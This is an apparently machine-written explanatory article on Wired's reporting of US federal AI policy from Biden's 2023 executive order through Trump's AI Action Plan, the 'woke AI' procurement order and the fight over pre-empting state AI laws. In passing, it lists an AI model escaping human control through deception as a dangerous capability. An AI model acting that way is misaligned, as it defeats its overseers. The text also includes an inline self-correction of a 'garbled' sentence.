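# Wired's coverage of US federal AI policy under Biden and Trump

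## Biden's 2023 executive order and Wired's first reports

Wired is an American magazine about technology and its effects on culture, the economy and politics. It first appeared in January 1993, is based in San Francisco and is owned by Condé Nast. From October 2023, its reporters followed the US government's policy on artificial intelligence (AI). They covered the executive order that Joe Biden signed that month, Donald Trump's revocation of it in January 2025, the AI Action Plan that followed, an attempt to stop the states from regulating AI, and the repeated remaking of the federal body that tests AI models.

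An executive order is a written instruction from the president to federal agencies. Fortune (2023) wrote that such a directive "can be enforced as law", which is true for the agencies. To impose a duty on private companies, however, a president must rely on a power that Congress has already granted by statute. An order also cannot appropriate money, and the next president can revoke it with a signature.

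Much of the work in Biden's order fell to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. NIST writes measurement standards and technical guidelines, but it is not a regulator and has no authority of its own to make companies follow them. Bloomberg Government's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump* recounts that NIST scientists had worked for decades on the techniques behind modern AI before the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022 made that work a national priority. The agency had a staff of about 3,400 and a total budget of just over $1.6 billion, and Government Executive's *Can NIST get it all done?* (2024) reported widespread doubt that this was enough.

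### What the order required

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Scientific American's *Biden’s Executive Order on AI Is a Good Start* puts its length at nearly 20,000 words. Almost all of the new duties on AI developers are in subsection 4.2 of the official text, published in the Federal Register as *Executive Order 14110* (2023).

That subsection gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from any company developing or planning to develop a "dual-use foundation model". The term covers a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) that performs well at seriously dangerous tasks or could easily be modified to do so. The order's examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make biological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and escaping human control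 through deception. A model still met the definition if the company added safeguards to the product it sold.

The company had to tell the government what training it was doing or planning and how it protected that training from intruders. It had to report who held the model's weights (the finished parameters, which anyone who steals them can run) and how it guarded them. It also had to share the results of red teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail or misbehave.

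Nobody knew how to apply this definition, as Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Time's reporter (Henshall, *Why Biden’s AI Executive Order Only Goes So Far*, 2023). So until the Commerce Department worked out something better, the order applied the duty to any model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations.

GPT-4, then OpenAI's best public model, fell below the reporting threshold. The research organization Epoch estimated that its training took about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold, so OpenAI did not have to report it under this rule. A successor trained with ten times as much computing power would have been at twice the threshold, and its developer would have had to report it before training began because the rule covered planned work. Epoch also found that the computing power used in training had been doubling every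 six months. At that rate, a fivefold increase takes about fourteen months. This fits an administration official's statement, at a briefing Scharre attended, that the threshold was meant to exclude existing models and cover the next generation.

The order set a much lower threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. A DNA model trained with 5 × 10^23 operations, a fortieth of the computation used for GPT-4, would have exceeded it.

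Scharre called computing power a "crude proxy" for what a model can do, which is what policymakers care about. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists also saw a perverse incentive, since a company that wanted to keep its secrets could look for ways to get the same performance while staying under the threshold. Both seem to be fair criticisms of any such threshold, but in late 2023 there was no better measure that a company could calculate before training.

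*Correction to the last sentence above, which came out garbled. It should read: "Both objections apply to any threshold of this kind, though computing power has the advantage that a company can estimate it before training starts."*

The order also required anyone with a computing cluster theoretically capable of 10^20 operations per second to report its location and size. At that maximum speed, a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in just under twelve days. Cloud companies would have to tell the government when foreign customers rented machines for large training runs, under rules the Commerce Department had yet to propose.

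Biden based the reporting requirement on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets a president direct private industry for national defense. Charles Blanchard, a former general counsel of the Air Force, told Henshall that using it to compel disclosure was already "very aggressive". He did not expect a lawsuit, because nearly all the companies were cooperating. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute objected to this use of the act, telling Politico that the law is about production, not restriction.

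Most of the order, though, assigned tasks to federal agencies. NIST had 270 days to write guidelines for red teaming and for safe development. The Energy Department had to build tools for testing whether models could contribute to nuclear, chemical or biological threats. *What's in Biden's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence?* (Dougall and Ostrowski, 2024) lists many more tasks, including speeding up visas for AI specialists, writing a report on the labor market and consulting the public on models whose weights anyone can download. Axios (2024) reported that a Stanford tracker listed 150 requirements, the largest group of which concerned hiring AI talent into government.

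### The first coverage

Wired ran a news story by Khari Johnson, *Joe Biden's Sweeping New Executive Order Aims to Drag the US Government into the Age of ChatGPT*, and a column, *Joe Biden Has a Secret Weapon Against Killer AI. It's Bureaucrats*. Both headlines are about the civil service, which the Stanford count suggests was a sensible focus. The Associated Press had a similar focus. In *Biden signing new AI order*, Boak and O'Brien (2023) described an "extensive to-do list" with deadlines of 90 to 365 days, the safety items coming first.

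It was less clear whether federal agencies could carry out the order. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor who had tracked earlier executive orders on AI, told Scientific American that agencies had verifiably carried out fewer than half of the actions in them. He added that less than one percent of new AI PhDs go into government. Kaushik was more hopeful. Only one department had produced the policy that Trump's 2019 AI order called for, but Kaushik attributed that to weak support from senior officials, and Biden's order had the White House behind it. The Commerce Department did meet NIST's main deadline, publishing its guidance on 26 July 2024, exactly 270 days after the order, according to Inside Global Tech (2024).

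Enforcement was the bigger gap, and the president's account of it was misleading. In *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order* (2023), Biden promised to make companies "prove" that their most powerful systems were safe before anyone could use them, and spoke of "independent test results". Subsection 4.2 required neither proof of safety nor independent testing. It required companies to report on their systems but set no safety standard for those systems to meet. Until NIST finished its guidance, companies had to report only the red teaming they had chosen to do in certain areas, such as biological weapons.

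Helen Toner of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Henshall it was "totally unclear" what would happen if a company reported that its model had failed. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation thought the government would step in and might even order the company to delete the model, since the Defense Production Act gives it broad powers. Blanchard thought that would be "a stretch". Hammond may have been right about the statute, but the text of Biden's order fits the narrower reading better, because it set out no procedure for using the statute that way.

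Scientific American's experts welcomed the order but thought it insufficient, partly because a later president could easily reverse it. Biden agreed that legislation was needed and said at the signing that Congress had to act.

### The AI Safety Institute

In November 2023 the Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute, a new body inside NIST, to develop safety guidelines and evaluate new models. Members of Congress tended to treat the institute as created by Biden's executive order, as in a press release from the Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee (2023), *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research*. But the order's provisions on NIST's tasks do not mention an institute, and Trump's later revocation of the order did not abolish it.

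On 14 December 2023, the Republican chairman of the House science committee, its senior Democrat and four colleagues from both parties wrote to NIST's director. They asked how the institute would award research money and who would oversee it, according to Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST’s new AI grant funding* (2023).

The institute depended on companies' goodwill. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Apple and Meta signed up in early 2024 to help with its guidelines, while Elon Musk's xAI and Tesla did not. That July, the institute released its first draft guidelines, on how developers can keep people from misusing powerful models, along with the other NIST documents. On 29 August, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute new models to test before release. GZERO Media (2024) called this perhaps the administration's biggest win on AI.

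The agreements were a real gain in access because they let government testers examine a model before its public release. But they were voluntary, and the testers had no power to block a release. If they found something alarming, they could only warn the company. By the end of 2024, industry groups representing Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and dozens of others were asking Congress to fund the institute and make it permanent, Bloomberg Government reported, though some people close to the incoming administration opposed it.

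### Wired's reports in 2024

In late January 2024 Wired reported that the requirement to tell the government about large training runs could take effect within days, according to SiliconANGLE's *Biden Administration to implement new AI regulations on tech companies* (2024). That timing is consistent with the order's 90-day deadline, which fell on 28 January. Wired also reported Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo's remarks at Stanford's Hoover Institution, where she described a survey that would make companies report "every time they train a new large language model".

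That was too broad, because the duty applied only above the computing threshold, which GPT-4 had not reached. SiliconANGLE's summary is broader still and describes companies testing "any new AI creations", though that may be SiliconANGLE's paraphrase and not Wired's wording. McKay's *U.S. Commerce Department Proposes New Reporting Rules for Frontier AI Model Providers* describes a fuller rule that the department proposed later in 2024. The rule would have required detailed reports from cloud providers and from developers of frontier models, the most capable models of the day.

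On 21 October 2024, Wired turned to the election with Geller's *A Trump Win Could Unleash Dangerous AI* (2024). According to a short account by the Norwegian technology site Digi.no, *Trump-seier kan slippe løs farlig kunstig intelligens* (2024), the main argument was that a Trump victory would probably end rules that protected Americans from misinformation, discrimination and other harms, because Trump objected to "woke" safety standards for AI.

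The repeal was easy to predict because the Republican platform had promised it, on the ground that the order held back innovation, as TechCentral noted. Its effects are harder to predict. Laws against discrimination and consumer fraud come from Congress and remain in force when an executive order is revoked, although agencies may then put less effort into applying them to AI. Biden's order had never banned any dangerous models, but the government stood to lose its right to be told about them. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, within hours of taking office.

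## From the revocation to the AI Action Plan, 2025

The Trump administration revoked Biden's AI order in one line of *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), also known as Executive Order 14148. It lists 78 Biden-era actions, with the AI order at number 59, between an order on Covid vaccination rules and one on sanctions in the West Bank. In the preamble Trump attacked diversity programs, border policy and "climate extremism", but not AI policy.

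### Two orders, three days apart

On 23 January Trump signed a second order, number 14179. The order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), made "global AI dominance" the aim of US policy and gave three White House officials 180 days to write a plan for achieving it. The same officials had to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, and agencies had to start undoing whatever conflicted with the new aim. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) had 60 days to revise two Biden-era memos on how agencies use and buy AI.

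The two orders are easy to confuse, partly because the preamble of the second states that it "revokes certain existing AI policies", although its later sections treat Biden's order as already revoked. Even the White House has mixed them up. Trump's December 2025 order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), credits the 23 January order with ending Biden's policy. His March 2025 letter to the Speaker of the House, printed in *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (White House, 2025), correctly attributes the revocation to Executive Order 14148. The 23 January order began a review whose outcome was still open.

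### What lapsed and what survived

The Council on Foreign Relations' *What to Know About the New Trump Administration Executive Order* argued that the repeal itself had little effect because agencies had essentially finished the tasks Biden gave them. This argument is fair for one-off tasks such as writing guidelines, but not for continuing duties. SC Media reported that the revocation halted the reporting requirements for dual-use foundation models.

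Those requirements were already vulnerable. *Trump's Week One Actions on AI, What's Affected, and What Comes Next*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that the Commerce Department proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024 but never finalized it. The rule on foreign customers of cloud companies, proposed in January 2024, was also never finalized. A general freeze on new regulations, which Trump also ordered on his first day, stopped both. The government therefore lost its instruction to collect this information before either rule was final.

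Other federal AI work continued. The AI Safety Institute stayed open because it relied on powers the Commerce Department already had. A pilot program that gives researchers computing power and data was due to run until January 2026, though Americans for Responsible Innovation thought it might stop taking new projects. Trump's first-day order also left in place a January 2025 Biden order on building AI data centers, as the law firm Wiley noted in *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO*.

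OMB replaced the two memos on 3 April, ten days late. Americans for Responsible Innovation had expected the limits on "rights-impacting" AI to be in danger, and OMB did drop that label, but it kept much of the substance. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the new memo on AI use still required agencies to manage risks, including risks to fairness, and to favor AI that is "safe, secure, and resilient". *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Congress's audit office, the GAO, counted 94 government-wide AI requirements in force in July 2025 from statutes, executive orders and OMB guidance. Each agency still needed a chief AI officer and a yearly inventory of its AI uses, and NIST still had to maintain its risk management framework.

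### The AI Action Plan

The White House published the plan, *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, on 23 July 2025. The lawyers Rubin, Damle and colleagues noted in *President Trump's AI Action Plan* (2025) that it is 28 pages long and not formally binding. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *America's AI action plan aims to gut regulation and expand manufacturing* (2025) counted more than 90 policies in it. The plan's text, archived by AGORA as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), calls these "recommended policy actions", many of which have a lead agency but no deadline.

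The plan has three pillars. The first, on innovation, takes up half of the plan's 30 sections. It covers repealing rules that slow AI down, supporting models that anyone can download, and giving federal employees access to language models if their work could benefit. It also acknowledges that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, and recommends a Defense Department research program on the problem.

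The second pillar, on infrastructure, would exempt some data center work from detailed environmental review, open federal land to construction and keep power plants from closing early. The third, on diplomacy and security, covers selling American AI to allies, keeping advanced chips from rivals and testing whether the most capable models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

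The same day, Trump signed three executive orders, which, unlike the plan, bind federal agencies. TechRepublic's *Trump Exec Order Mandates No 'Woke' AI in Government* described the signing event as co-hosted by the All-In podcast. Order 14318 speeds up federal permits for data centers. Order 14319 is about "woke AI". Order 14320 creates a program to export "full-stack" packages of American AI, from chips to applications.

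### The "woke AI" order

*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), Executive Order 14319, allows agencies to buy a large language model, the type of system behind chatbots, only if its developers followed two principles. The first is "truth-seeking": a model must answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. The second is "ideological neutrality": a model must not slant its answers toward "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), and developers must not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

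The order has no definition of bias. It defines DEI instead, as including:

- suppressing or distorting facts about race or sex;
- manipulating how a model's outputs represent race or sex;
- incorporating concepts "like critical race theory, transgenderism, unconscious bias, intersectionality, and systemic racism";
- discriminating by race or sex.

A tester could check a model for suppressed facts or unequal treatment. "Incorporating" a concept is much harder to test for, because a model cannot accurately summarize research on unconscious bias without using the concept. The order probably allows such a summary when a user asks for one, but the definition doesn't include that exception.

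Trump's examples included a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers in pictures, which matches an episode with Google's image generator. Google quickly fixed the tool, but Fortune (2025) reported that the "Black George Washington" moment remained an example of AI bias for Elon Musk, Vice President JD Vance and other Republicans. Two of the order's three examples involve images, but its binding rules cover only models that generate text.

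The order also applies only to what the government buys, so a company that sells nothing to federal agencies has no duties under it. Its preamble states that Washington should be "hesitant to regulate" how models work in the private market. A federal supplier could offer the government a separate version, though changing the product for everyone may be cheaper.

Vendors also have a fairly easy way to comply, which makes the order milder than its title suggests. They can meet the neutrality principle's requirement to be open about ideological judgments by disclosing a model's system prompt (its standing instructions), specifications or test results.

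### From principles to contract terms

OMB's guidance, due on 20 November 2025, came out three weeks late. In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, budget director Vought (2025) required agencies to put the two principles into every new contract for a language model. Agencies also had to add the principles to existing contracts where feasible, before extending those contracts at the latest. By 11 March 2026, each agency had to update its purchasing rules and give staff a way to report answers that broke the principles. The memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

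At a minimum, a vendor must supply an acceptable use policy, a summary document about the model or its data, guidance for users, and a channel for complaints. Large AI companies already publish such documents. For more sensitive uses, an agency can ask for system prompts, details of content filters, and the results of bias tests, such as paired questions on political topics. It can also ask what the developer changed to satisfy any government other than the US federal one, which would include US states. Agencies should avoid demanding model weights where they can. Contracts should make the requirements "material" to payment, so that an agency can terminate for default if a vendor refuses to fix a problem.

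Vought's memo restates the neutrality principle but drops the words "such as DEI". Agencies have since differed on whether to include them. The General Services Administration, which buys for the rest of the government, named DEI as an "ideological dogma" in a draft clause of March 2026, according to Fox Rothschild's *What GSA's New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026). The draft would also have made a contractor that lost its contract over the principles pay "reasonable decommissioning costs", a penalty taken from Trump's order. The agency later issued a revised version with liability caps and trade secret protections and took comments until 3 August, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*.

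The Department of Energy issued *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to its contracting officers, on 8 May, two months after OMB's deadline for updating purchasing rules. The letter's contract clause bars AI systems from favoring or disfavoring "any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" by default. If a vendor fails to fix a violation, the department can withhold payment, suspend features or terminate the contract. The clause does not mention DEI or decommissioning costs. For now, the letter exempts the management contracts under which outside organizations run most of the national laboratories.

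The same letter defines bias as "systematic prejudice or unfairness in AI outcomes" and cites the government's duty to serve all citizens "equitably". Vendors must test for both demographic and ideological bias. Most of this would have been familiar to civil rights lawyers during the Biden years, which suggests how much the order's meaning depends on the officials who write the contracts.

The administration's case for these requirements is stronger than the word "woke" suggests. Any buyer can set specifications, and a model that distorts facts to suit an agenda is a poor tool for a government that serves people of every political view. Trump's order also required OMB to avoid excessive detail and allow for technical limits.

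The main objection is that nobody can say what counts as neutral. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, called neutrality an "impossible, vague standard" that the administration could use for its own ideological ends. Axios' *Trump's AI Action Plan gives AI industry lots to smile about* (2025) quoted the group and reported that Missouri's attorney general had already tried to crack down on chatbots whose answers were critical of Trump. The R Street Institute's *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China* supported the plan but listed the bias provisions among its "unnecessary regulatory elements".

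The contract language supports the critics' complaint about vagueness. Neither the order nor the memo sets a score that a model must reach. The Energy Department's clause calls for bias testing on "Contractor provided, government approved Government-defined test suites", which leaves it unclear who writes the tests. This doesn't establish whether officials will abuse their discretion, and the disclosure route and the chance to fix problems give vendors some protection. Still, the government decides whether a vendor has failed, and payment depends on its decision.

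### Wired's headline and the plan's text

Wired's article on the plan had the headline "Trump's AI Action Plan Is a Crusade Against 'Bias'—and Regulation". The first half of the headline is right about the plan's tone but exaggerates how much of the plan concerns bias. Only one of the 30 sections is mainly about bias, and it contains three of the more than 90 recommended actions. One would remove references to misinformation, DEI and climate change from NIST's risk framework. Another became the purchasing order. The third would test Chinese models for Communist Party talking points, which is also a search for bias, but not the kind American critics had in mind. The plan uses similar language elsewhere, attacking "cultural agendas" in international codes of conduct and "radical climate dogma".

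The second half of the headline is more accurate. The plan's first section would have OMB work with every agency to revise or repeal rules that unnecessarily hinder AI. It would also reopen Federal Trade Commission cases from the Biden years and steer federal money away from states with burdensome AI laws. The infrastructure pillar would loosen rules under the Clean Air Act and the Clean Water Act. The two halves of the headline are also in tension, since vetting models for ideology is itself a form of regulation, as R Street's complaint implies.

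The administration justified deregulation mainly by competition with China. According to the plan, American energy capacity has stagnated since the 1970s while China has rapidly built out its grid, and AI is too important "to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and crypto, said in a second Fortune (2025) report that trying to stop technology "is like ordering the tides to stop". FedScoop reported that industry largely agreed. The argument is stronger for power lines and permits, where delay is obviously harmful, than for dropping reporting duties, which would have applied to only a few very large developers.

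Critics thought the plan put speed ahead of safety, and some doubted it would even help industry. Tech Policy Press' *The Trump AI Action Plan Is Deregulation Framed as Innovation* warned that replacing Biden's safeguards with "ideologically driven directives" invited lawsuits and another reversal under the next president. That is a real drawback, though Biden's order shared it.

Parts of the plan do call for more government control. It recommends new export controls on components of chipmaking machines and location checks on advanced chips to catch smuggling. It would require institutions with federal research funding to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers, and it would enforce this requirement rather than rely on voluntary promises. The renamed AI Safety Institute would test frontier models for national security risks.

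However, that testing was to happen "in partnership with" developers, and the plan did not restore Biden's requirement to report large training runs. Wired's headline was therefore right about regulation of companies that build models. The plan's text pointed toward tighter rules for chipmakers, but practice was less consistent. The week before the plan came out, Nvidia and AMD announced that the administration would let them sell some advanced AI chips to China. In March 2026 the government withdrew a planned rule on AI chip exports, and a former official told Reuters that the withdrawal probably reflected disagreement inside the administration (Freifeld, 2026).

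## The attempt to stop states regulating AI

Two months before the AI Action Plan came out, Republicans in Congress tried to suspend most state laws on AI. They put the measure into Trump's tax and spending package, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. Because the package was a budget reconciliation bill, the Senate could pass it by a simple majority instead of the 60 votes most bills need to get past a filibuster.

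### The House ban

The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Committee Print* (2025) contains the original text, which would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. Ordinary preemption replaces state law with federal law, but this moratorium would have paused state laws without putting any federal rules in their place.

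The ban covered far more than chatbots. It also applied to "automated decision systems", defined as any process based on machine learning, statistical modeling or data analytics that produces a score, classification or recommendation to influence or replace a human decision, which would include ordinary credit scoring.

States could still have enforced laws that mainly helped companies deploy AI, as well as general laws that treated AI the same as other systems doing a comparable job. A state could therefore have applied its ordinary discrimination law to hiring software, but probably not a law requiring companies to test hiring algorithms for bias. The House version also exempted criminal laws, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Law Preemption Report* (2025).

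The House passed the package in May by a single vote. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, said afterwards that she would have voted no if she had known about the AI provision, in which case the whole bill would have failed.

### The argument over a patchwork

Supporters objected to companies having to follow different rules in every state. "You can't have a patchwork of 50 states," said Senator Bernie Moreno of Ohio (Fortune, 2025). Others argued that this would slow American companies in their race with China (The Texas Tribune, 2025). Adam Thierer, the R Street analyst who had objected to Biden's use of the Defense Production Act, proposed a "learning period moratorium" in May 2024. He warned of "over 1,000 AI-related laws" in R Street Institute's *AI moratorium removed from ‘Big, Beautiful Bill’ in 99-1 Senate vote*.

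That figure seems to count proposals, since an article Thierer co-wrote in May 2025 was titled "1,000 AI Bills". The advocacy group Public Citizen estimated that the moratorium would override more than 200 state laws. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*, a newsletter article critical of the moratorium, cites that estimate. Its author questioned whether the laws really conflict and invited supporters of the moratorium to name two state laws with incompatible requirements. Neil Chilson of the libertarian Abundance Institute pointed to 57 different definitions of AI in state legislation but gave no example of a direct contradiction.

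An exception in California's privacy law seems to prevent a conflict with Colorado's AI law. Colorado's law required companies to keep hiring data to prove they had not discriminated, while California's lets people have their data deleted, except for data that a company must keep for other legal reasons.

The patchwork argument applies even when state laws don't contradict each other. Fifty sets of definitions and paperwork add costs, especially for small firms, and if companies follow the strictest state's rules everywhere, that state in effect sets national policy. According to Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (2025), Vice President Vance made a similar complaint, arguing that federal preemption would keep "progressive" states from controlling AI's future.

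Opponents argued that Congress had passed almost no AI rules of its own, so suspending state laws would often leave no AI-specific rules at all. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sympathized with the wish for simpler regulation but wrote that the moratorium would bring "the worst of both worlds", with no state action and no national policy. Even Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who championed the moratorium, had said in February 2025 that "we can't preempt something with nothing". The lack of a federal replacement was the moratorium's main weakness, because the burden of a patchwork of state laws is a much better reason to write a national standard than to go ten years without one.

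### The Senate's broadband condition

The House ban risked violating the Senate's Byrd Rule, which bars a reconciliation bill from including provisions whose effect on the budget is merely incidental to their purpose. Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore tied the moratorium to funding. The committee's text of 5 June offered $500 million for AI infrastructure through a federal broadband program, on the condition that states pause their regulation of AI, as Roll Call (2025) reported.

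The program, known as BEAD, already had $42.45 billion to bring broadband to places without it. Cruz said only states that chose to take some of the new $500 million would have to pause their laws. The Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank, disagreed in *The Senate’s AI Pause May Take Billions in State Broadband Funds Hostage*. The draft of 25 June applied the condition to money under "this section", which was the law governing the entire program.

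The Senate parliamentarian had approved the provision but reopened the question on 26 June. According to Obsolete, a new text the next day protected states that refused the new money, but a state that accepted any of it would still put its share of the $42.45 billion at risk.

That was a poor bargain for most states. An equal split among the 50 states would have given each $10 million of the new money and about $850 million of the existing fund. Actual shares varied widely, and the pressure to sign would have been greatest on poorer, more rural states. Montana's share of the existing fund equaled 22 percent of its state budget, compared with 0.3 percent for New York. Many of the states most tempted to sign were therefore Republican ones that had passed few AI laws, while California and New York could more easily refuse.

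### The compromise and the ELVIS Act

Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, wanted to defend her state's ELVIS Act of 2024, which protects musicians against AI imitations of their voice or likeness made without permission. On Sunday 29 June, she and Cruz agreed on a compromise that cut the moratorium to five years and listed exemptions for laws on child sexual abuse material, children's online safety, and people's names, likenesses and voices.

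The House ban would probably have suspended Tennessee's ELVIS Act. *The AI Moratorium*, by Arnold and Bullock (2025), lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI, notes that laws like it almost exclusively target AI systems and their outputs. Tennessee would therefore have struggled to present the act as a general law that treats AI like any other technology. The ban's exemption for criminal laws could have saved any criminal penalties in the act, but not a singer's right to sue.

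Under Cruz's version, Tennessee could have kept enforcing the ELVIS Act by turning down the new money. If it took the money, it would have had to stop enforcing the act for ten years, unless the act counted as a "tech-neutral" law. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz Releases Updated Budget Reconciliation Text* gives intellectual property laws as an example of exempt tech-neutral laws. But it was doubtful that the ELVIS Act would qualify, because it focuses on AI.

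The compromise exempted voice laws, but only if they placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. If Tennessee tried to enforce the act against a company whose model sang in a living performer's voice, the company could sue to stop the state, arguing that a law written mainly for AI burdens AI disproportionately. If a court agreed, Tennessee would lose the exemption.

Tennessee might have replied that the burden test applied only to the last exemption listed, the common law (law that judges make through their decisions). Arnold and Bullock thought this reading unlikely. A comma separated the test from the list, which suggested that the test covered every item. The common law is also so general that it would rarely burden AI in particular, so a test for that item alone would have had little purpose.

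They accepted that other readings were possible, and a judge might have been reluctant to rule that an exemption for voice laws protected hardly any of them. But Tennessee would have had to win that argument in court, possibly against several companies. The compromise also kept the link to broadband funding, so refusing the money was still safer.

Critics quickly noticed the problem. Arnold and Bullock published their analysis on Sunday night. On Monday the privacy group EPIC (2025) cited the ELVIS Act as an example of a law the exemption might not protect. A coalition of more than 130 organizations made the same argument about child safety laws, which "burden AI systems by design", according to *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*, a collection of reactions that the Senate Commerce Committee's Democrats released.

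### Blackburn's statement to Wired and the 99–1 vote

On Monday afternoon, while the Senate voted on a long series of amendments, the moratorium still looked likely to survive. Communications Daily's *Senate Democrats Eye BEAD Reconciliation Amendments as Vote-a-Rama Begins* (2025) reported that the deal had brought Republicans closer to keeping it. Cruz later said that Trump had called the compromise "a terrific agreement".

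Blackburn withdrew from the deal that night. "This provision could allow Big Tech to continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives," she told Wired. Time's *Senators Reject 10-Year Ban on State-Level AI Regulation* (Perrigo and Chow, 2025) quoted the statement and credited Wired. Blackburn added that Congress should not block state laws until it had passed "federally preemptive legislation" such as her Kids Online Safety Act.

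Cruz told Punchbowl News that "the night is young" when asked about Blackburn's withdrawal, according to the Washington Examiner's *Republican deal to limit AI regulations in GOP megabill falls apart*. But Blackburn had already joined Maria Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, on an amendment to remove the provision. The Senate adopted the amendment by 99 votes to 1, after 4 a.m. on Tuesday 1 July.

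Wired's report was accurate but not exclusive. Axios (2025), the Washington Examiner and The New York Times published the same statement word for word, so Blackburn's office evidently sent it to several newsrooms. The statement announced a decision she had already made, and there is no evidence that its publication in Wired or elsewhere changed a vote.

Blackburn's decision mattered because, by Axios's calculation, removing the provision would take four Republican votes even if every Democrat voted for it. Rand Paul and Josh Hawley had reportedly signed a letter from Blackburn against the provision, and Susan Collins of Maine helped to offer the amendment, so Blackburn was the fourth. She had been under pressure from both political sides. Besides the advocacy groups, Perrigo and Chow named the Trump ally Steve Bannon, who said he had called her personally, and the conservative lawyer Mike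 Davis.

The opposition was weaker than the lopsided vote suggests. Perrigo and Chow reported that Republicans gave up on the provision once they saw it lacked the votes, and Cruz voted to remove his own proposal. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it, and a person with knowledge of the matter told the reporters that his vote may have been a mistake. If Blackburn had stood by the deal, the vote would probably have been close.

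### Preemption after the vote

Supporters did not give up. Brett Guthrie, who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, promised that "we're still gonna work it", according to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog. Three weeks after the vote, the AI Action Plan proposed withholding federal AI money from states with "burdensome" AI regulations, which revived the idea of a funding condition without needing a vote in Congress.

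In November 2025, House Republican leaders considered adding preemption of state AI laws to the annual defense bill, and Trump backed the push on social media. In *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, the Center for American Progress pointed out that a measure outside reconciliation would need 60 Senate votes, including some from Democrats. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation* reports that the attempt failed in early December.

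Trump then acted alone, through an executive order of 11 December. The text later printed in the Federal Register directed the Justice Department to create a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department had to publish a list of "onerous" state laws, and states on the list would lose access to some of their BEAD money. Other agencies had to consider making grants conditional on a state's promise not to enforce such laws. The order also called for a proposal to Congress that would spare state laws on child safety, data centers and governments' own use of AI. These exemptions applied only to the proposal, so the task force could still challenge laws in those areas.

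An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so this one relied on lawsuits and financial pressure. By late November 2026, neither the task force nor the Federal Trade Commission had won a court ruling that federal law overrides a state AI law. The commission's policy statement on the subject, due in March, was still a proposal in July, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In May 2026, Colorado replaced its AI law, which the order had criticized by name, with a weaker one based on notices to consumers. Pending suits from xAI and the Justice Department may have helped persuade legislators.

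Unlike the moratorium, the 2026 proposals in Congress offer federal rules in exchange for blocking state laws. Senator Blackburn now wants national legislation. *America Needs One Rulebook for Artificial Intelligence* (Blackburn, 2026) promotes a draft that would make companies responsible for preventing harm to children and protect artists from AI copies. This fits her earlier statement to Wired, in which she objected to blocking state laws before Congress passed its own.

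In June, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that would bar state laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years. In return, large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks, as Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reported. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A Senate draft in September went further and would let the government block unsafe models while overriding state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

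Obernolte and Trahan's current bill, the FRONTIER Act, is much narrower than the 2025 moratorium. It would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers to disclose risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. The ELVIS Act covers none of these areas. On 19 November Trahan called for "floor preemption", under which states could keep any law more protective than the federal one. That approach has better prospects from January 2027, when Democrats will control both chambers of Congress, but the bill would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

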